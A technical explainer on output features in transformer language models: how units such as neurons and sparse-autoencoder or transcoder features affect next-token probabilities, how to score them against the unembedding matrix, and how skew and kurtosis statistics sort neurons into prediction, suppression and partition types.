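# Output features in transformer language models: how to find them, test them and relate them to the unembedding matrix

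## What an output feature is and how it can reach the next token

An output feature is an internal unit of a language model whose activity makes particular next tokens, or a category of them, more or less likely. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. One output feature may raise the chance of "hair", "Hair" and "hairs", and another may lower the chance of any number that could be a year. Researchers study such features in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Many output features act near the end of the computation, where the model turns internal numbers into words, so a researcher can check a guess about what a feature does against the text the model produces.

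### One forward pass

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a single pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps one vector, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in its embedding matrix. The residual stream vector holds 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and can hold tens of thousands in large models.

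Each layer then makes two additions. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in roughly this way, for the vector x at one position:

x_mid = x + Σ_h attn_h(x and the positions before it)

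x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Some models, such as the Pythia family, compute attention and the MLP in parallel, but in both designs the layers only add to the residual stream. The last layer's output is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact. It describes the residual stream as a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

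Three operations turn the last vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales it. In the version that GPT-2 uses, LayerNorm, this means subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Researchers usually fold the learned scale and shift that follow into the neighbouring matrices. The unembedding matrix W_U then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, by taking the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row. In GPT-2 Small, this turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Some works, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), write the same matrix with one column per token. Finally, softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that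 the outputs are positive and sum to one.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature can therefore raise a token's logit and still make that token less likely, if it raises competing tokens' logits more.

The simplest path to the next token skips the layers. The current token's embedding passes along the residual stream directly to the unembedding, and the product W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix, gives its effect. Since this path carries nothing from earlier tokens, it can only help with pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. The layers add everything else that affects the prediction.

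### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The smallest ready-made part of an MLP is the neuron. An MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is now the normalised input, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and each entry is one neuron. A neuron has input weights, a row of W_in, which fix what makes it fire. It also has output weights, a column of W_out, and when it fires it adds a multiple of that column to the residual stream.

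Many neurons have more than one meaning, which makes them inconvenient units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once. But the paper also shows that a neuron can mix meanings even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model can predict that context's token perfectly but has to split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average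 loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training on next-token prediction favours the mixed neuron.

Researchers therefore often replace neurons with learned units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train, after the language model is finished, on activation vectors from one place inside it. It has an encoder and a decoder:

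a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training pushes x̂ to match x while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the decoder columns for the few active features. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Because they decomposed neuron activations, their decoder columns reach the residual stream only through the MLP's output weights. An SAE trained on the residual stream has decoder columns that write to it directly.

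A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. Because it imitates a step of the computation rather than describing a state of the model, as an SAE does, a researcher can trace one feature's influence on another across the MLP from the weights alone. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders trained at Anthropic, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

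These dictionaries are approximations and are not part of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which they had chosen to exclude easy cases. "This feature writes that vector" is therefore shorthand for saying that the feature contributes that vector to a dictionary's reconstruction.

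### The read side and the write side

In both SAEs and transcoders, feature i's row of the encoder matrix W_enc determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. Its column of the decoder matrix W_dec, called the write vector, is what the feature adds to the output when it activates. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a feature should be defined as both vectors together, because either one can carry a clear signal when the other does not.

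Both sides of a feature can be compared with the vocabulary. On the read side, the tokens whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the encoder vector tend to switch the feature on. For a transcoder feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to European, mainly Polish, surnames. On the write side, multiplying the write vector by the unembedding matrix, which is called direct projection, gives the tokens that the feature promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, Liu and Deng found that features with a coherent set of read-side tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features with a coherent set of write-side tokens were almost absent at the start and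 made up more than half of the features in the last layer.

An input feature is a feature best described by the tokens or contexts that activate it, and an output feature is one whose activity changes the probability of an identifiable token or set of tokens. The same feature can be both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither does alone.

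### Three working definitions, and where they part

People decide whether something is an output feature in several ways. Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on one prompt, and label a feature "say X" if it promotes continuing with the token X. For example, when the model completes an invented organisation's acronym with "DAG", a "say DAG" feature contributes to that token's logit. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah draws a more abstract distinction between a feature X, which detects some property, and its counterpart say(X), which causes the model to produce an output that would trigger X. In his view, the unembedding vectors approximate the say(X) features of the last layers.

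In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead identify output features by measuring their effect. They amplify a feature on a neutral prompt and score it by how much this raises the top tokens from its direct projection in the model's next-token predictions. Features with a high output score count as output features.

The broadest definition treats an output feature as an action. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) suggested that some features might represent actions, much like the motor neurons that drive muscles, rather than properties of the input or intermediate knowledge. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for neurons whose output weights show a clear function, regardless of what activates them.

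These definitions agree on easy cases. A feature in layer 22 of Google's Gemma-2 has five spellings of "hair" at the top of its direct projection and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produces fluent text about a girl whose hair is a mess. A feature in layer 8 similarly has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its projection, which would suggest the label "say primary". Yet Arad and colleagues measured an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified the feature very strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. The feature represents a word the model has already read. It can still affect the output by making the words that follow "primary" more likely, but a score based only on the tokens in the projection does not measure this effect.

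The suppression neurons described by Gurnee and colleagues cause a different disagreement. They lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis, so they are plainly actions, but "say X" describes them badly. The output score fits them no better, because it measures whether the highest-ranked tokens in a projection become more likely, and the tokens these neurons suppress are at the bottom of the ranking. The neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress, so a label based on when they fire would get the direction of their effect wrong.

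The same work also describes entropy neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 models. These neurons change how spread out the whole next-token distribution is, but they mostly preserve the order of the tokens and don't target particular ones. A definition that requires an output feature to raise or lower the probability of an identifiable set of tokens therefore includes suppression neurons but excludes entropy neurons, however much entropy neurons affect the output.

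### Three routes to the output

Much of this disagreement arises because a feature can influence the next token in more than one way. Suppose a feature with activation a and write vector w adds a·w to the residual stream.

On the direct route, that vector stays in the residual stream until the end, where the unembedding maps it to logits along with everything else in the stream. If the final normalisation divides by s, the feature contributes a·W_U w / s to the logits, ignoring the subtraction of the mean. Each component's contribution can be separated this way because the stream is a sum. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls this technique by its common name, direct logit attribution.

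The vector can also affect the next token through later layers, since any later head or MLP reads the stream with a·w in it. For two transcoder features at the same position, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one's activation is a times the dot product of its write vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Attention heads can also carry the contribution to other positions, and the contribution can itself change where a head attends. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium that makes a head in the next layer attend more to the marker at the beginning of the text. The head has very little to copy from that position, so the neuron in effect reduces the head's output. The neuron's direct projection would not reveal this effect.

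How much of a feature's effect travels this way depends heavily on the layer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted SAE features that respond to a single vocabulary item, at every layer of several models. Deletions in early layers disrupted later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

The last route is through the normalisation scale. A large a·w changes the standard deviation of the final vector, which divides every other contribution. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits 4 and 2, so softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27. A feature can therefore reduce the model's confidence in the leading token even if it writes nothing in favour of either token.

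The direct effect of a feature is its effect by the direct route alone, with the later layers' outputs and the normalisation scale held at their original values. The total effect is the whole change in the output when someone alters the feature and recomputes everything after it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the two a precise form for neurons in the last layer. They replace neuron i's activation n_i with its average n̄_i, which turns the final vector x into

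x′ = x + (n̄_i − n_i) w_out

and then measure how much the model's loss changes, as an absolute value averaged over many tokens:

TE(i) = E | L(W_U LN(x)) − L(W_U LN(x′)) |

DE(i) = E | L(W_U LN(x)) − L(W_U LN*(x′)) |

L is the loss, including softmax, and LN* normalises x′ using the divisor from the original x. For a feature in the last layer, any gap between the two numbers comes from the normalisation scale. Stolfo and colleagues found no significant gap for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large one for the entropy neurons. For a feature from an earlier layer, the gap also includes the effects of later layers, which may reinforce or oppose the direct effect.

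Papers use the word "direct" differently. The "direct" edges in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs include influence that passes through attention heads, with the attention patterns frozen. That influence belongs to the later-layer route under the definitions above.

The distinction between what a feature detects and how it affects the output matters in practice because most feature labels are based on activating text. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and summarises them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave such labels an input test and an output test. For the input test, they checked whether sentences written to fit the label activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. For the output test, they separately amplified the feature and two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of generated text matched the label. Compared with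 labels built from the tokens a feature promotes, labels from activating text generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by wide margins. Someone who relies on the usual labels to choose a feature for steering may therefore be choosing it for what it detects rather than for its effect on the output.

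## Scoring a feature against the unembedding matrix

Direct projection multiplies the unembedding matrix by a feature's write vector to show which tokens the feature promotes. It takes the least compute of any method for this because it needs no text. The results are exact for the feature's direct path to the output, as long as the final normalisation scale stays fixed.

### From the write vector to the logits

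Let r be the last residual vector at some position, and suppose that a feature with activation a and write vector d has contributed to it, so that r = r_rest + a·d. After centring r and dividing it by its standard deviation s, LayerNorm multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias β. Only the division depends on the input in a nonlinear way. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, set out how to fold the other steps into the matrix that follows. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by C = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where n is the number of entries and 1 is a column of ones. Applying the gains is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix G. So the logits are

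W_U (G C r / s + β) = (1/s)(W_U G C) r + W_U β

From here on, W_U means the folded matrix W_U G C, and b means the constant last term. Splitting r into its two parts gives

logits = (1/s) W_U r_rest + (a/s) W_U d + b

The middle term is the feature's direct contribution. For a token t with row u_t in W_U, it equals (a/s)(u_t · d). The constant b is the same for every input and isn't part of any feature's contribution. Models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama and Gemma, don't subtract a mean or add a bias, so only the gains need folding.

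The vector W_U d contains one score per token and doesn't depend on the prompt. A single matrix multiplication computes these scores for a whole dictionary of features. The prompt affects only a and s, which scale all of a feature's scores by the same factor.

Folding is easy to get wrong. TransformerLens, a Python library that many interpretability researchers use, used to fold the normalisation and centre the unembedding whenever it loaded a model. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 3.0.0 (April 2026) introduced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise, and the developers removed the old loader in September 2026. Old analysis code moved to the new loader can therefore leave out the gains without warning. Preprocessing can greatly change measures based on weights. When Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed a standard score for links between attention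 heads in GPT-2 Small on preprocessed weights, only 16 of the 60 strongest links were still among the top 60.

### A worked example

In this example, a model has three residual dimensions, a vocabulary of four tokens, and RMSNorm with gains of 1. A feature has write vector d = (1, 0, 0) and activation a = 3, and the final scale is s = 2, so the factor a/s is 1.5. Without the feature, each token would have probability 0.25.

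| Token | Row of W_U | Score u·d | Change in logit | Change after centring | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1.5 | 0.538 |
| dog | (1.8, 0.4, 0) | 1.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 | 0.399 |
| Paris | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.027 |
| the | (0.2, 0.2, 1) | 0.2 | +0.3 | −1.2 | 0.036 |

The odds of "cat" against "Paris" rise by a factor of e³, about 20. The odds of "cat" against "dog" rise only by a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35, so the feature promotes animal words but has little effect on which animal the model predicts.

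The fifth column comes from subtracting the mean score of 1 from each score, then multiplying by 1.5. Subtracting the mean lowers every logit by 1.5 but doesn't change the probabilities in the last column, because it multiplies every exponential in softmax by e^−1.5, and this common factor cancels.

Centring does make the table easier to read. The logit of "the" rises by 0.3, but its probability drops from 0.25 to 0.036 because the logits of "cat" and "dog" rise much more. The centred change is −1.2, which matches the direction of the drop. The signs don't always match, because the change in a token's probability depends on how its logit change compares with those of the tokens that are already likely. If "cat" started with a probability of 0.97 and the other tokens with 0.01 each, the same feature would lower the probability of "dog" from 0.01 to about 0.008, although its centred change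 is +1.2.

### How researchers came to read weights as tokens

Direct projection grew out of a method for reading whole residual vectors, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* in 2020 and called the logit lens. The method applies the unembedding to the residual vector after a middle layer, as though that layer were the last, to get a guess at the next token. In the largest GPT-2 model, these guesses moved gradually towards the final prediction and were often sensible well before the last layer. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top guess at one layer was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive".

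Someone could build a model that computes exactly the same function as a trained transformer but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then show nonsense. The post gives two reasons why trained transformers don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the layers in the same coordinates, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons don't guarantee that the lens will work, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

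Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the unembedding to MLP weights instead of residual states. Because the unembedding is linear, it can be applied separately to each vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. They split an MLP's output into one term per neuron and showed that each term multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by exp(a u_t · d). They called u_t · d the static score and a the dynamic coefficient. They left LayerNorm out of the derivation and checked separately that their findings held with it. The paper's claim that a positive product raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it does not always hold, because it treats the softmax denominator as constant, but the feature changes it. The token "the" in the example above is a counterexample.

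Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices, including those of the attention heads. They point out that the projection needs a linear output head, which GPT models have. BERT puts a small nonlinear network before its output matrix, so the scores no longer add up in the same way. The same calculation works for sparse autoencoders, with a decoder vector in place of a neuron's output weights.

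### Row lengths and rare tokens

The score u_t · d depends on the angle between the two vectors and on the length of the token's row. If the example had a fifth token with the row (3, 9, 9), one that never occurs in real text, it would score 3 and rank first, ahead of "cat". But most of its row is orthogonal to d, so its cosine with d is only 0.23, compared with 1 for "cat" and 0.98 for "dog".

In GPT-2 Small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that tokens with long rows tend to have strongly negative entries in the constant b, so the model seldom predicts them whatever the prompt. Many of these tokens are rare, and some are "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which entered the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text. Many of the 141 known glitch tokens don't occur at all in a public corpus of 9 billion tokens. A few glitch tokens have short rows, so a cut-off on row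 length would miss them.

Dividing by row length, which turns dot products into cosines, lowers the rank of tokens with long rows. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored tokens against attention heads, not single features, but row length affects both kinds of score in the same way. With raw rows, the average rank correlation between a token's row length and its score was 0.73. When they first subtracted the mean row and then divided by length, the correlation was −0.15.

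The rows should be centred before they are divided by their length, because the rows of GPT-2 Small share a common component, with an average cosine of 0.52 to their mean. This component has no effect on softmax, but it affects the rows' lengths and angles. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that dividing by length without centring first nearly removed the relation between a token's row and its general likelihood, while centring first preserved it.

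The dot product is the change in the logit, so it is the right score for predicting what the model will do. An unused token at the top of the list does become more likely, but if its probability was one in a billion, a 90-fold increase makes no practical difference. For naming a feature, the cosine with centred rows gives a cleaner list. Some researchers instead delete unused tokens before ranking the rest.

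### Which scale to use

LayerNorm's gains scale some dimensions more than others, so they can change an update's direction and reorder the tokens. Dar and colleagues ignore LayerNorm on the grounds that normalisation changes only an update's size, but that is true only of the division by s. With d = (1, 1, 0) in the example, "dog" scores 2.2, and "cat" and "Paris" both score 2. Raising the first gain from 1 to 3 puts "cat" first with 6, followed by "dog" with 5.8 and "Paris" with 2. There is no good reason to leave the gains out, since folding them in takes almost no computation.

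The division is harder, because s is calculated from the whole residual vector, and a write vector alone doesn't determine it. Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to the write vector by itself. In the example, this divides (1, 0, 0) by its own root mean square, 0.577, and gives scores of 3.46, 3.12, 0 and 0.35. The order is the same as before, because RMSNorm divides every score of a feature by the same positive number. However, the method discards the write vector's length, so (0.01, 0, 0) would get the same scores.

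Giving all features the same length is useful for some purposes because it makes the shapes of their score distributions comparable. One of Liu and Deng's measures is the entropy of a softmax over the 100 highest scores, which is low when a few tokens stand out. Entropy depends on scale, and without normalisation almost all the features in the layer they plotted had values close to the maximum. To defend the approximation, Liu and Deng compared rankings with and without it in 128 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.99. But those rankings used scores for attention between features, so they provide little evidence about whether the approximation preserves comparisons of token scores across features.

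In models with LayerNorm, another mistake is to apply the whole operation, including the bias, to a single write vector. This adds the constant b to every feature's scores, so tokens that the model often predicts move up every list, whatever the feature does.

The alternative is to run the model on a passage where the feature is active and record both a and s. This gives the feature's contribution in real logits, which can be compared with that of other features. The result holds only for the position where a and s were recorded, so a fair summary needs many passages. Listing a feature's top tokens doesn't require this, but any claim about how much the feature matters does. Raw scores can't support such a claim, because doubling d and halving a doubles every score without changing the model's output.

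### Single logits, differences and capped logits

A single logit is convenient because a researcher can sort the whole vocabulary by it, but its zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two tokens' logits has a direct meaning. Since the odds of A against B are the exponential of that difference, the feature multiplies them by

exp((a/s)(u_A − u_B) · d)

Centring does not change the logit difference. The drawback is that someone has to choose B, and the result depends heavily on that choice, as comparing "cat" with "Paris" and then with "dog" shows. Logit differences work well when a prompt has two obvious candidates. For a first look at an unknown feature, centred single logits are more suitable because they compare each token with the vocabulary average.

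Because of the exponential, doubling the activation also squares the odds ratio if s is fixed. In the example, an activation of 3 multiplies the odds of "cat" against "Paris" by 20, an activation of 6 by about 400, and an activation of 0.3 by only 1.35. A weakly active feature therefore hardly affects the prediction, which may partly explain why text that activates a feature weakly is often harder to interpret than text that activates it strongly. In a real model, a very strong activation also changes s, so the squaring is then only approximate.

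Some models apply a nonlinear function after the unembedding. Gemma-2 replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The direct projection then gives a feature's effect before the cap, and the effect after the cap also depends on each logit's starting value. A contribution of 3 raises a logit from 0 to 2.99, but it raises a logit that was 30 before the cap by only about 1.2. Centring the scores for reading is still safe, but centring the weights changes the predictions, because subtracting the same amount from every logit before the cap changes the gaps between them after it. For example, two tokens with uncapped logits of 30 and 20 end up 5.4 apart, but subtracting 20 from both first makes the gap 9.6.

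### What a list of top tokens leaves out

Most people encounter the direct projection as a list of the ten or so highest and lowest tokens on a feature's page in an online database. The list is short because, as Dar and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can read a sorted list of 50,000 tokens. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024) examines all the scores for SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The scores typically form roughly a bell curve, with a few high outliers that are often related tokens. The short list works well for features with this pattern.

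Reading a feature's top tokens works badly when the feature shifts a large class of tokens by a moderate amount. The full distribution for feature 89 shows that it promotes many kinds of all-capitals tokens, and it helps the model predict longer words in capitals, but its top tokens suggest only pairs of capital letters that follow a space. Feature 4467 is even harder to identify from its top tokens. It raises tokens that don't begin with a space, which make up about a third of the vocabulary, and ten examples wouldn't make that clear. Summary statistics of the whole distribution can pick out such features.

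The low end of the list is usually less helpful. For feature 6649, the highest tokens relate to statistics and the lowest have no visible theme, and according to the same post, it is rare for both ends to make sense. The post gives one plausible exception, a feature that raises "Mr" and boys' names and lowers words associated with women. The low end may be less helpful because MLPs mostly work by promoting tokens. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten strongest neuron contributions per layer in a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these contributions gave it an average score of 1.3. When a token lost first place, the average was 0.1, so it mostly lost because others overtook it. If few features other than suppression neurons serve to lower particular tokens, most features' lowest scores will be largely accidental.

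A readable list can also mislead, because people are good at finding patterns. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for concepts in the 30 highest tokens of 120 output vectors from the smallest GPT-2, where a concept had to cover at least four tokens. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The difference shows that the method detects real patterns, but a theme shared by four or five tokens out of 30 is weak evidence about any one feature.

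In models with tied weights, such as GPT-2, a coherent list may also describe the feature's input. Feature 18206 has girls' names at the top of its list, and it often fires on such names, most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". Because the same matrix embeds and unembeds tokens, the projection alone doesn't show whether the feature predicts a name or represents one already in the input. This problem is worst in early layers.

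Liu and Deng deleted features to test whether they affect their top tokens. In 16 tests on layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took up to 100 features whose top tokens formed a coherent set and paired each with an incoherent feature that had a write vector of similar length and was active at the same position. Deleting the coherent feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. This suggests that a feature with a coherent list strongly affects the first token on it. But Liu and Deng measured only the size of the change, not its sign, and tested only the first token on each list, so the result doesn't show that a feature promotes every token on its list.

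## Searching a whole model for output features

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and sparse autoencoders add tens of thousands of features for every layer they cover, so nobody can read every feature's token list. Scoring all the features by direct projection takes little compute, so researchers reduce each feature's scores to a few numbers and inspect the features with unusual values.

### The shape of a feature's scores

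Let s_t be a feature's score for token t, V the number of tokens and μ the mean score. Three statistics describe how the scores are spread around the mean:

variance σ² = (1/V) Σ (s_t − μ)²

skew = (1/V) Σ ((s_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ ((s_t − μ)/σ)⁴

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation, so skew is positive when the most extreme scores lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it. Raising deviations to the fourth power removes the sign and magnifies large deviations, so kurtosis is high when a few tokens have scores far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis".

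The table gives these statistics for some invented features in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.0002 | 71 | 5,000 |
| Ten tokens at −1, the rest at 0 | 0.0002 | −71 | 5,000 |
| Half the tokens at 1, half at −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten tokens at 1, the rest in a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0102 | 0.19 | 4.8 |

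When ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.014, so each of the ten lies about 71 standard deviations above the mean. They make up 0.0002 of the vocabulary, so the skew is 0.0002 × 71³, or about 71, and the kurtosis is 0.0002 × 71⁴, or about 5,000. When half the tokens score 1 and half score −1, every token lies one standard deviation from the mean. The cubes cancel, so the skew is 0, and the fourth powers all equal 1, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

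Real features give small scores to nearly every token, and this background greatly affects the kurtosis. If the background scores follow a bell curve, the same ten tokens raise the kurtosis only from 3 to 4.8, even though they are still ten standard deviations from the mean. Roughly, a token z standard deviations from the mean adds z⁴/V to the kurtosis. One token at 20 standard deviations adds 3.2, more than the ten tokens at 10 standard deviations combined. A single glitch token with a long row in the unembedding matrix can therefore make an ordinary feature look special. When Gurnee and colleagues surveyed whole models, they avoided this problem by calculating the statistics from cosines, which ignore the lengths of both the token's row and the neuron's output weights.

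### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort neurons in GPT-2 Medium into types. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew because they raise the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One of them raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. One of them lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Partition neurons have high variance because they move most of the vocabulary. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers tokens that don't, so it influences whether the next token starts a new word.

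Prediction, suppression and partition neurons were especially common among what the paper calls universal neurons. A universal neuron fires on the same inputs as some neuron in copies of the model trained from other random starting points. Only 1,253 of the model's neurons met the paper's threshold, but in the later layers almost all of these were one of the three types.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. All five copies of GPT-2 Medium showed this pattern. GPT-2's tied weights could have produced it artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The results were largely the same.

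This finding qualifies the view that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model first promotes candidate tokens and then trims or recalibrates them at the end. Many prediction and suppression neurons also act on the same class of tokens, such as years, which they take as a sign that the model combines several imperfect estimates of whether a year comes next. Both ideas fit where the neurons are in the model and what text they fire on, but the researchers did not test them by switching these neurons off.

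### Neurons that can fire in either direction

The sign of the skew reveals whether a GPT-2 neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens only because the neuron's activation is hardly ever negative. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17. Most recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons instead, which multiply two readings of the input:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

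Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its output weights to the residual stream in one context and subtract them in another.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B that promotes "when" in the contexts where it acts most strongly, even though "when" is at the bottom of its direct projection and the projection's skew would make it a suppression neuron. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest negative activation was −6.14 and its strongest positive one was 2.67, and a negative activation times a negative score raises the logit. To guess the activation's usual sign from the weights, Gerstner and Schütze check whether the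 neuron's two input vectors point in similar or opposite directions, but they don't consider this guess very trustworthy. Running text through the model is more reliable. Standard SAE features don't have this problem, because their activations are never negative.

Gerstner and Schütze also counted the types in OLMo-7B. They found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons, mostly in the final layers, while more than 99% of the model's 352,256 neurons had no type. These counts depend on the chosen cutoffs, so they don't show that output neurons make up less than 1% of the model. Gerstner and Schütze chose the variance cutoff so that exactly 1,000 neurons would count as partition neurons, then set the kurtosis cutoff high enough that the groups didn't overlap. The resulting kurtosis cutoff was about 234, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 10 when they plotted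 the skews of the last four layers.

### The same statistics for SAE features

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* applies the same statistics to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The features with the highest kurtosis promote very small sets of tokens, and the clearest outliers promote tokens that close an open bracket or quotation. Partition features have high variance and low kurtosis, and in the clearest cases their scores form two separate humps, which correspond to whether a token begins with a space and whether it begins with a capital letter. Other features with high skew promote digits, words in capitals or verbs in a particular form.

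Suppression features don't match suppression neurons well. They have negative skew but low kurtosis, so they suppress broad classes of tokens rather than a few. They may be partition features that act in narrower contexts. The post doesn't give exact cutoffs or count the features of each type.

### Testing for a category of tokens

Skew and kurtosis work badly for finding features that promote medium-sized categories. The post's set of verbs ending in "-ing" contains 1,873 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. If a feature's effects on tokens followed a normal distribution, except that these verbs were shifted up by two standard deviations, its skew would be 0.22 and its kurtosis 3.3, which would make it hard to tell from an ordinary feature. To find such a feature, a researcher has to propose the category and then test whether a feature separates its members from other tokens.

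Gurnee and colleagues did this with several hundred yes-or-no properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each property, they measured how much of the variance disappears when the tokens are split into those that have the property and those that don't:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(no) + β σ²(yes)] / σ²(all)

β is the share of tokens with the property. This measure favours large categories. Suppose a feature scores the members of a category 1 point higher than other tokens, over a background with standard deviation 0.1. If the category contains half the vocabulary, the split removes 96% of the variance. If it contains ten tokens, the split removes only 2%, although the ten tokens are just as far from the rest.

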